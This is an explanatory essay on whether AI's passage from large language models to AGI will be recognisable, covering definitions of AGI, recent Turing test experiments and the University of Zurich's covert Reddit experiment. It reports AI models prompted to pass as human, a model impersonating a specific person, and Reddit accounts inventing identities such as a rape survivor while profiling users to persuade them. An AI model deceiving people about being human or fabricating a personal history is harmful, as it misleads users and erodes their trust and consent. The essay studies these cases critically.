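# Will it be clear when AI passes from large language models to artificial general intelligence?

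## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with roughly the breadth and level of ability of a human. Today's leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and then go through further training to answer, reason and act. People disagree about whether the arrival of AGI will be obvious or hard to distinguish from the steady improvement of existing models. Some think it has already happened. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters in September 2026 that he personally believes the company has reached AGI. He left users to decide whether its new model, GPT-6 Astra, meets the definition. The disagreement is partly about what the systems can do, but a good deal of it is about what the words mean.

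### How a language model becomes an agent

Training starts with a very large amount of text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times. Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Reliably continuing "the capital of Peru is", for example, requires some knowledge of geography.

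At this stage, a network only continues text. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, people or automatic checks score its answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favor answers that scored well. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to work on reinforcement learning, pre-training (the prediction stage) and alignment (training a model to behave as people intend).

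An agent is a model that takes actions as well as answering questions. The model writes an action, such as a click, a search or a line of code, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as new input. The model then writes the next action, and this loop repeats until the task ends. Astra can lay out a circuit board in design software or fill in a draft tax return this way.

The software around a model, called the harness, supplies the model's inputs, memory and tools. It matters partly because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a long job soon exceeds that limit. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, therefore lets Astra keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows.

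The harness clearly affects scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems.) ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward whatever notes it selects. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Either score is defensible. The benchmark's makers keep their harness plain so that weaknesses show and comparisons stay fair, while commercial developers tune theirs to each model, as OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains.

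So it is not obvious what we are judging when we judge an AI. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools. They concede that the result is odd, rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Evaluating the whole system also means that a large jump in ability can come from changes to the software around a network, with no change to the network itself.

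### Three ways of defining AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper on military technologies. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently proposed it in 2001 as a title for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Researchers adopted it partly out of frustration with projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024). They wanted a word for machines that could do more than one thing. They were contrasting AGI with narrow programs, not with large language models, which did not yet exist.

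Some definitions of AGI are based on economic work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." In principle, one could test this by comparing humans and AI at each job in an economy. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) describe two difficulties with this approach in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Some abilities that seem part of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined price. Also, a system produces economic value only once someone deploys it, so legal or social obstacles could hide an ability it already has.

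Goertzel's definition of AGI emphasizes learning. An AGI must have some self-understanding and self-control, cope with varied problems in varied settings, and be able "to learn to solve new problems" that were unknown to it at its creation. A system that outperformed every accountant would still fail this test if it could only ever do accounting. Legg, with Marcus Hutter, later described intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In its history of the term, jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* recounts that this definition drops the requirement of self-understanding because a machine might not share human mental processes.

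The word "learn" has an important ambiguity. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or within the context window, whereas robust behavior would require them to keep new knowledge and skills over time, an ability usually called continual learning.

Morris and colleagues propose a grid instead of a single threshold. One dimension is performance, how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill. The other is generality, the range of tasks on which it does that well. Physical tasks do not count, but learning new skills does. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. Morris and colleagues chose the examples in the table.

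| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and Gemini, in early versions |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None at the time |
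| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None at the time |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None at the time |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None at the time |

People use the word AGI for quite different levels of the grid. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's economic definition at about the Exceptional level and Legg's idea of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, at Competent. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGI because of their generality. That use of the word corresponds to Emerging, three levels below Exceptional. Applying the grid still takes judgment. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong in the sample and what share of them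 a system must pass, though they guess that the share is very high but short of 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too.

### One system, several verdicts

GPT-6 Astra makes a good test case, because it is strong and its scores are uneven.

Astra seems to fall short of the charter's economic definition, which requires outperforming humans at most valuable work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave leading models tasks from the regular work of their research group, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a person's. Astra averaged 65%, tying for first place. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not meet the group's standard for an employee either, Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). One research organization is a small part of the economy, so these results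 are evidence against the claim but fall some way short of refuting it.

Astra does better under the learning definition, at least on one reading. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are new to the player, and Astra finished 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median human tested. That is learning to solve new problems in a fairly literal sense. It is less clear whether Astra retains anything it learns in one game, beyond the notes a harness saves. Goertzel himself, after using Astra, told Musser that it did only what he could do on his own, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

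Astra is plainly general, but its level on the grid is an open question. OpenAI reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. These scores are of limited help because the grid requires percentiles of skilled adults, and a system with a low score can still outperform most professionals if the tasks are hard enough. "Competent AGI" looks like a defensible reading of the evidence, but there is no agreed set of tasks to confirm it. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues still found large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

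In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) did this exercise more formally, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The Levels grid did not, and neither did definitions based on learning efficiency or psychological testing. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes the psychological approach, scoring systems from 0% to 100% on tests designed for people and reserving the term for 100%. The economic definition gave no answer because there was too little evidence that AI was replacing labor. Aguilera Briones worked alone in selecting and scoring the definitions, and newer models have made some of the evidence out of date, so I would not rely on the individual verdicts. But the definitions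 still measure different things, so measuring one more accurately does not settle whether a system meets the others.

### Mistaking a machine for a person

"Is this a machine or a person?" and "Is this AGI or only an LLM?" are separate questions that are easy to confuse. The first is about identity, and a guess can be checked with whoever set up the conversation. The second is about ability, and people usually ask it about something they already know is a machine. They can't check an answer to it unless they have first agreed on a definition of AGI.

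In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. This game, now called the Turing test, made being indistinguishable from a human seem like a measure of intelligence. Morris and colleagues argue that in practice the test often shows how easy it is to fool people. They reject it as a benchmark for AGI because modern LLMs pass some versions of it.

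An AI system can be limited or very able, and it can seem like a machine or like a person. All four combinations are possible. A pocket calculator is limited and obviously a machine. ELIZA, a chat program from 1966 that mostly rearranged its users' own sentences, was far more limited than any modern model, yet some people responded to it as though it understood them. GPT-4.5, which passed a Turing test in 2025, was much more capable than ELIZA but well short of today's best systems. Able systems that don't seem human are just as common. Nobody mistakes AlphaFold for a human scientist, and people who open ChatGPT to use Astra know that they are using software. The remaining combination is a very able system that people mistake for a person, as might happen if an agent as capable as Astra answered a company's email under a human name.

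So fooling someone is weak evidence of general ability, and being recognizable as a machine is hardly evidence against it. I think passing as human and having general ability are still somewhat related. Burnell and colleagues include social cognition among the ten faculties they would test, and a machine that could pass for a human colleague through months of demanding work would have shown a great deal of ability, much more than a few minutes of conversation require.

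### What a clear line would require

"LLM" refers to a way of building a system, and "AGI" refers to a level of ability. One system could therefore be both, just as a ship can be both wooden and ocean-going. An LLM that reached the required level would not have to stop being an LLM, so a clear line between the two would have to depend on something other than how the system is built.

The transition could be clear from how the systems are built. If AGI needed some new component, perhaps one that provides continual learning, the engineers at least would know when it was added. Outsiders might not, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be hard to separate even when they do.

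It could also come from a threshold of ability that people accept, but the prospects for that look worse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on even the year. The jasmi.news essay predicts that some company will declare AGI and everyone will argue about whether it counts, while the world looks much as it did the day before. Agreement is hard partly because it takes more evidence to show that a system is an AGI than to show that it isn't. Morris and colleagues observe that testers can show a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Showing that it is one takes a broad collection of tasks that testers keep adding to. Critics can therefore go on finding exceptions for a long time, and some will be important.

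Three disputed questions remain for the cases to test. The first is whether people easily mistake a capable AI for a human, and under what conditions. The second is whether this mistake requires deception or whether people may also make it unaided. Deception means intentionally causing or sustaining a false belief, by statement or by concealment. The third is which markers, if any, would settle whether a system is AGI. A marker is an observable result that someone proposes as evidence that a system is AGI and not merely a better LLM, such as a benchmark score, meeting a standard of reliability or success in a job.

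## The Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed, and stricter versions

In 2025 OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in which judges compared it with a real person and had to say which was human. They chose the model in 73% of games. This is some of the best experimental evidence on whether people mistake a capable AI for a human, but the conversations were short and between strangers, and the experimenters had told the model to pass as human. Stricter versions of the test change some of these conditions, with mixed results.

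### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by looking at how people normally use the words, since an opinion poll could then answer the question. He replaced it with a question based on a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of a judge, who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which by putting written questions to both. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the judge. Turing asked whether the judge would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

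The game appeals partly because it produces a definite result. *Turing's Brainchild*, an introduction to the paper, compares it to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns a delicate judgment into something nobody can dispute. But Turing left many of the rules open, including whether the judges should be experts and what reward they should get for being right. In the version most researchers now treat as standard, the judge converses by text with one machine and one person, and both try to convince the judge that they are human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human.

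People often quote a pass mark of 70%, which comes from a prediction in the same paper. Turing expected that by about the year 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that this was a forecast, not his criterion for passing. In the three-party game it would correspond to a win rate of only 30% for the machine. The usual standard today is 50%, the rate at which judges do no better than guessing. Chat programs of the 1990s fell far short of both marks. Entries in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, came nowhere near what Turing had envisaged, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*.

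### How the experiment worked

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describe an experiment whose results they first released in 2025. They recruited 284 people. They ran the experiment first with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, then replicated it with 158 workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

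Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw a split screen, with a person on one side and an AI system on the other, and sent the first message to each. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and nobody could send two in a row. After five minutes, or sooner if they felt ready, judges said which witness was human, how confident they were and why. They were not told whether they were right. The experiment produced 1,023 usable rounds. The typical conversation had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes, so a judge might see only about four replies from each witness.

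A language model can write a paragraph almost instantly, which would have revealed that it was an AI. The software therefore delayed each AI message based on the number of characters involved.

The AI witnesses were GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and ELIZA, which was included to check the judges. If inattentive judges picked at random, any machine would win half its games and appear to pass. A low score for ELIZA would show that the judges could spot at least one machine.

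GPT-4.5 and Llama each played with two different prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and gave it context such as recent news and the instructions that human players received. The persona prompt also told it to play a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so the experiment tested something close to the best impersonation they could find.

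### The win rates

The table gives the win rate of each AI witness in the five-minute games, as Jones and Bergen report them.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) | 38% |
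| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) | 21% |

The headline figure of 73% pools the two populations. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 111 of 147 games in one and 74 of 107 in the other, or 185 of 254 overall. Each judge met this version of GPT-4.5 only once, so a few gullible judges cannot account for the result. With 254 games, chance could move the figure by about five or six percentage points in either direction, which would still leave it far above 50%.

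Llama's pass is weaker than GPT-4.5's. Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. Llama met that standard among the undergraduates with a win rate of 45%, but 49 wins in 108 games is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. The standard is also easier to meet with fewer games. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt would pass among Prolific workers, where it won 42% of only 76 games, although it clearly failed with the undergraduates. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 avoids this problem because it won significantly more than 50% of its games in both groups.

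The table also shows that 30% is an undemanding threshold. GPT-4.5 exceeded it with the plain prompt, and a program from the 1960s came within three percentage points of it among Prolific workers.

If GPT-4.5 were indistinguishable from a person, judges would be right half the time. Its win rate of 73% means they were right only 27% of the time, so they must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) discuss an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen and argue that judges scoring below 50% are a sign of a badly run test, since a machine should never seem more human than a person does. Jones and Bergen answer that judges compare each witness with their own idea of what people are like, and some real people fit that idea poorly. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well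 as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. This explanation seems reasonable, but it means that the win rate depends on what judges expect of people and of machines, and those expectations will change.

### The persona and the deception

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants.

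Jones and Bergen do not think this undermines the pass. Every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and a developer could train the persona into a model instead of prompting for it. But they concede it matters that the models couldn't work out for themselves how to seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen similarly distinguishes being able to appear human from being able to figure out what that would take. On this reading, some of the credit for the 73% belongs to the people who wrote the prompt. This does little to reduce the risk of fraud, since a persona takes a few minutes to write.

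The plain prompt, like the persona prompt, included the line "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." All the language models had instructions to deceive, and the persona made some of them better at it. In the university's article, Jones describes the test as "a game about lying for the models." No condition tested a machine that would say what it was if asked. Jones and Bergen note that a language model without instructions to deceive would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI.

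The experiment shows that people easily mistake a model for a human when someone has set it up to pass as one. It can't show how often people would make that mistake if nobody had told the model to pass as human, or if they had no reason to suspect a machine. The judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine, and people rarely get that warning in ordinary life.

### What the judges asked

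Judges mostly made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about things like the witness's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences (a game could fall into several categories). In 19% they asked whether the witness was human. They asked about knowledge and reasoning, the kind of questions Turing had imagined, in only 12%.

Asking about the weather or about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, perhaps because a model's training text includes many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to override a model's instructions, but few did either. These tricks may have helped, or the people who thought of them may have been better judges anyway.

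Judges mostly gave reasons of style, such as typos, tone and how smoothly the conversation went, and some just had a feeling. One of the more reliable reasons was that a witness didn't know something. A language model has taken in far more text than anyone could read, and it can answer questions that would stump most people. Ignorance is therefore some evidence that a witness is human, even in a test of intelligence, and a model has to hide how much it knows. Turing anticipated a version of this problem when he supposed that a machine could avoid exposure in arithmetic by making deliberate mistakes.

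Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it was so unlike the AI they knew. One thought that an AI would not be so rude. These judges were in effect comparing witnesses with commercial chatbots, which are polite and well informed, unlike ELIZA.

Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy across the two populations. The undergraduates did somewhat better than the Prolific workers, possibly because they could ask a supposed fellow student about campus slang or lunch spots. Even so, most of them picked the persona version of GPT-4.5 over an actual fellow student.

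### Human likeness and intelligence

The test is of little use for judging AGI unless seeming human requires general ability. Some critics doubt that it does, and the experiment gives them some support. ELIZA won 23% of its games and GPT-4o won 21%, but a measure of general ability should have put GPT-4o ahead, because it could write essays and working computer code.

The effect of the persona supports the same conclusion. A page of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without adding to its scientific knowledge or ability to reason, so a large part of the score measures something else.

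Jones and Bergen accept much of this, but not the suggestion that the models won through superficial tricks. In the three-party game, the judge always compares the model with a real person. A model might lose for a superficial reason, such as an overly formal style, but to win half its games it has to seem more human than the person in half of them. They suggest treating the test as a measure of human likeness. Intelligence is one part of that, and may have looked like the hard part in 1950. The test results would then complement benchmarks, which can be too narrow.

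Their reply shows that GPT-4.5 did outdo people at what the judges were checking, which for most of them was whether a stranger could chat casually for a few messages. It is weaker evidence about other abilities. Casual chat takes real social skill, which many definitions of AGI would count, but it is a small part of what they require. And if judges can identify a machine because it knows too much, a more capable system could do worse on the test unless it also became better at hiding what it knows. It is therefore hard to tell from a rising or falling win rate whether AI is progressing toward AGI.

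### Longer games and better-motivated judges

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a third study in which every game lasted a full fifteen minutes. They recruited 205 more people on Prolific, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games (89 of 150), Llama 56% (84 of 151) and ELIZA 17% (16 of 95).

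Both language models passed again in fifteen-minute games, so time pressure does not explain the original result. However, GPT-5's margin over the human witnesses was only just significant, and its score was well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 had reached among Prolific workers. That gap could be due to the different model, the longer game, or both. Llama is a cleaner case because the model stayed the same. Its win rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%, a drop that chance could easily produce. Extra time may still help judges a little.

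Rahimov and colleagues think the judges had too little reason to try. They note that Jones and Bergen paid no bonus for correct answers, did not quiz players on the rules, and used the same people as both judges and witnesses. They see the judges' trouble with ELIZA as a sign of this.

Their own experiment compared an easy test with a stricter one. In the easy test, a person chatted for two minutes with a single partner, always an AI, and then said whether it was human. In the stricter test, a judge had five minutes with a person and an AI side by side. Both humans first had to pass a short quiz. If the judge was right, each earned a bonus that doubled their 50-cent pay, so the human witness had a reason to help the judge, as the woman does in Turing's game. When the model was prompted to act human, judges were right in 18 of 41 easy games (44%) and 22 of 31 strict ones (71%). Without that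 prompt, they were right in 68% of easy games and 93% of strict ones.

The direction of this result is plausible, but the experiment doesn't overturn GPT-4.5's pass. It used Llama 3.2 1B, which has about 1/400 as many parameters as the Llama model that Jones and Bergen used. Several conditions also changed at once, so nobody can tell how much the bonus contributed. The two percentages are on different scales too. In the easy test, "human" was always the wrong answer, so a trusting person who always gave it would score zero, whereas guessing in the strict test would score about 50%.

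Rahimov and colleagues also describe two earlier three-party tests that machines clearly failed. Sharon Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and their judges caught GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría ran ten games of about seven minutes over WhatsApp, and judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine. Longer conversations may have helped the judges, but both tests used older models, and GPT-4.5's results depended heavily on its prompt. Jones and Bergen leave the most demanding combinations of conditions to future work, including expert judges, practice with feedback, payment for accuracy and games of an hour or more.

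### Differences that people miss

A model's conversation can differ detectably from a person's even when human judges can't tell them apart. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) had software identify the conversation with the human witness in 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. The original judges had been right in 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was right in 89%. Two language models acting as judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were right in 78% and 76%.

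The persona reduced the accuracy of both the language models and the people. Claude's accuracy fell from 96% against witnesses without a persona to 59% against those with one, and human accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy held steady, presumably because slang and a shy manner do not remove the statistical traces it detects. But it was right about ELIZA only 59% of the time, whereas both language models were right every time. Hager and colleagues suggest that GPTZero is closer to a detector of language models than of AI in general.

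The text therefore contained differences that could be used to tell the models from humans, but the human judges mostly missed or misread them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had an advantage over those judges, though, because they came out after the models they were judging and may have been trained on examples of those models' writing. A new model might be harder to detect.

People do worse still when they only read a conversation, as they often do online. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, showed 109 students transcripts from an older Turing test. The students were right 48.6% of the time, while the judges who had asked the questions were right 64.8% of the time. The students judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human in 78% of cases, and actual humans in only 58%. The two groups came from different populations, so not all of the gap is due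 to reading. But the students correctly identified ELIZA 85% of the time, which suggests that they were trying and that the language model was hard to detect.

### Tests without limits

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004) argues in *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985, that the Turing test is theoretically interesting only if it is unrestricted. The judge must be free to ask anything one could ask a person, including very odd questions. Nobody can prepare answers to all of them in advance, so a machine that answered them well would need broad knowledge and the ability to combine it in new ways. Dennett thinks people underestimate how hard the test is because they forget about the odd questions. They then run easier versions and judge the results too generously.

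He explains the point with a mock test for great cities. A city passes if a visitor can, in a single day, hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish. Any city that offers all this probably offers much more. But the test would stop working if a small town set out to pass it, because the town could hire some musicians, athletes and a cook, and rent a painting. A short conversation is a similar spot check, and it is much less informative about a machine with a persona chosen for the occasion than about one whose makers weren't preparing for it.

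Jones and Bergen did not restrict the topics, so judges could pose puzzles or a chess problem, as Turing's sample questions do. Conversations were limited to five minutes and 300 characters per message, but the judges' choice of questions may have limited the test more, since many of them asked about the witness's day. Dennett's argument depends on judges using their freedom to ask harder questions.

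An unrestricted test now has a different drawback. A judge could quickly identify the machine by asking for a poem in six languages, because the machine would succeed where a person would fail.

The best-known plan for a demanding test is a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that a computer will pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who predicts that none will. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules they agreed on. Three judges each interview four candidates by text, one computer and three people they do not know. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. An interview is nearly thirty times as long as the median conversation in the five-minute games, which gives judges time to return to earlier answers, or to teach the candidate something and check whether it has learned. The fifteen-minute results slightly support Kurzweil's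 prediction, but two hours with determined judges is a much harder test than fifteen minutes with casual ones.

### Imitating a particular person

Another way to make the test harder is to ask a machine to pass as someone the judge knows. In November 2026 Wellyanto and colleagues published the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge chats with two players and has to say which is a particular friend. Before involving an AI, they tried it with ten groups of three people who knew each other well. Judges found the real friend in 17 of 30 games, which is not reliably better than guessing. The rules made this harder, because players had to discuss a set scenario, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and could not ask personal questions unrelated to it.

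The team then used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model several generations behind today's best, to build an impersonator of its lead author. Software searched an archive of about 434,000 messages from roughly ten years of his conversations and gave the model the passages most relevant to the current chat. The model also received a personality profile, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. The judges, twenty friends who had known him for two to thirteen years, believed every player was human.

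In one round, the model competed against a friend who was also trying to imitate the author, and judges chose the model in 7 of 10 games. In another, it competed against the author himself, and judges chose the real author in 13 of 20. These samples are too small to show that the model imitates him better than his friends do, or that judges can tell it apart from him.

If the judges in the first comparison had guessed at random, the chance of seven or more of the ten judgments favoring the model would be (120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or about 17%. Counting results equally lopsided in the other direction doubles this to 34%. The same calculation gives 26% for 13 of 20, so random guessing would produce results like these quite often. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly the ranges of true rates that fit the data, run from 40% to 89% for how often judges prefer the model to a friend and from 43%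 to 82% for how often they pick out the real author. Both include 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The data therefore do not show that the model beats his friends or that it is indistinguishable from him.

The judges' later comments are more informative than the totals. Several thought the imitation was overdone, with too many emojis and the same greeting in the same format three times. One noticed that it didn't push back when insulted, though the author would have. When the researchers asked directly whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. The other 14 had not, but none of them had been told to look for one.

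The game also separates imitation from deception, which Jones and Bergen's prompts combined. The researchers told Gemini how to write like the author, but didn't tell it about a judge or a rival, or ask it to deceive anyone. They deceived the participants themselves by letting them believe that everyone was human. A system can therefore help deceive people without being told to, if those who deploy it mislead them.

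Settling the matter would take a larger study. If friends could really pick out the author 65% of the time, an experimenter would need about 85 games to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from guessing. Nobody can run more games with the same system, because the researchers destroyed the message archive when the study closed and the version of Gemini they used has been retired.

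## When people take an AI for a person: Reddit, a shop and ELIZA

The language models in those Turing tests had instructions to pass as human, and the friends in the imitation game did not know that an AI was playing. But people may also take an AI for a person when nobody deceives them, so honest developers and operators might not be able to prevent the confusion.

People can mistake a machine for a person in at least four ways. The operator may conceal the machine. Someone may tell the model to pose as a human, as the Turing test experimenters did. The model may make a false claim about itself that nobody requested. Or the observer may assume that a person is there. The first two are plainly deception, because somebody means to cause or sustain a false belief. The last two are a better test of the claim, because there may be no deceiver.

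### Hidden accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a mark called a delta.

The researchers' unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains how the system worked. Software first removed any post that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models might lack. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, another model also inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the last condition, a version of GPT-4o trained on comments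 that had earned deltas wrote the reply. The system generated 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The account posted the winner after a random delay, usually about fifteen minutes and at least ten.

Sources give different counts of the experiment's output. The draft, which describes the experiment as still under way, covers 1,061 posts. The technology news site The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), a study of the archive that the forum's moderators later released, reports 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

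The replies were persuasive. The draft reports that 18% of personalized replies, 17% of generic ones and 9% of those in the forum's own style earned a delta, compared with about 3% of human replies. These rates exclude the more than half of posts that were no longer on the site. The Decoder's totals give a rate of about 8%, still well above the human rate. Because the forum bans undisclosed AI, most people who awarded a delta presumably thought they were answering a person, though a delta doesn't prove this.

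*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments." This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers relied on their own observation and did not ask users what they thought. Users may also have kept quiet because the forum's Rule 3 bars accusations of bad faith. When the CMV Mod Team (2025) revealed the experiment in *META*, it had to reassure members that Rule 3 did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts in that post. By then Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, and only 13 were still active. Reddit's systems may have caught suspicious account behavior without anyone recognizing the text as AI.

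Some of the comments contained outright lies about the writer. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and others posed as a trauma counselor and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archive and found a first-person claim to some identity in 42.9% of comments. The other 57% contained no such claim. There is no report of users challenging those either, so an ordinary username on a forum meant for people was apparently enough for users to assume that a person was writing.

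It is unclear how many of the invented biographies the researchers asked for, because the archive does not link comments to the instructions behind them. But the researchers say they reviewed every comment, so they let the false ones through whatever the instructions were. They also falsely told a model that users had given informed consent, in the prompt for profiling users quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

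### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the moderators about the study only after collecting their data. They apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. The CMV Mod Team replied that it would have refused permission, and filed an ethics complaint. It also objected that the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without going back to the ethics commission.

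The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee called the study exceptionally challenging. Its non-binding advice to the team was to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it judged that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate given their importance.

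Others thought the harm was much greater. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, and asked whether its members would still trust that they were not arguing with bots. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers then decided not to publish. They also permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

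Part of the disagreement was about whether researchers could have learned the same things with consent. The moderators pointed to OpenAI, which had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without involving its members. That method can measure how convincing an argument is, but not whether people in a live discussion notice that a participant is an AI. The Zurich study barely tested this either, because its only evidence was that nobody complained.

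The experiment supports only the conclusion that people will treat an AI's comments as human when an operator hides the AI well. Nearly everything about this deployment was deceptive, so it can't show what would happen without the deception.

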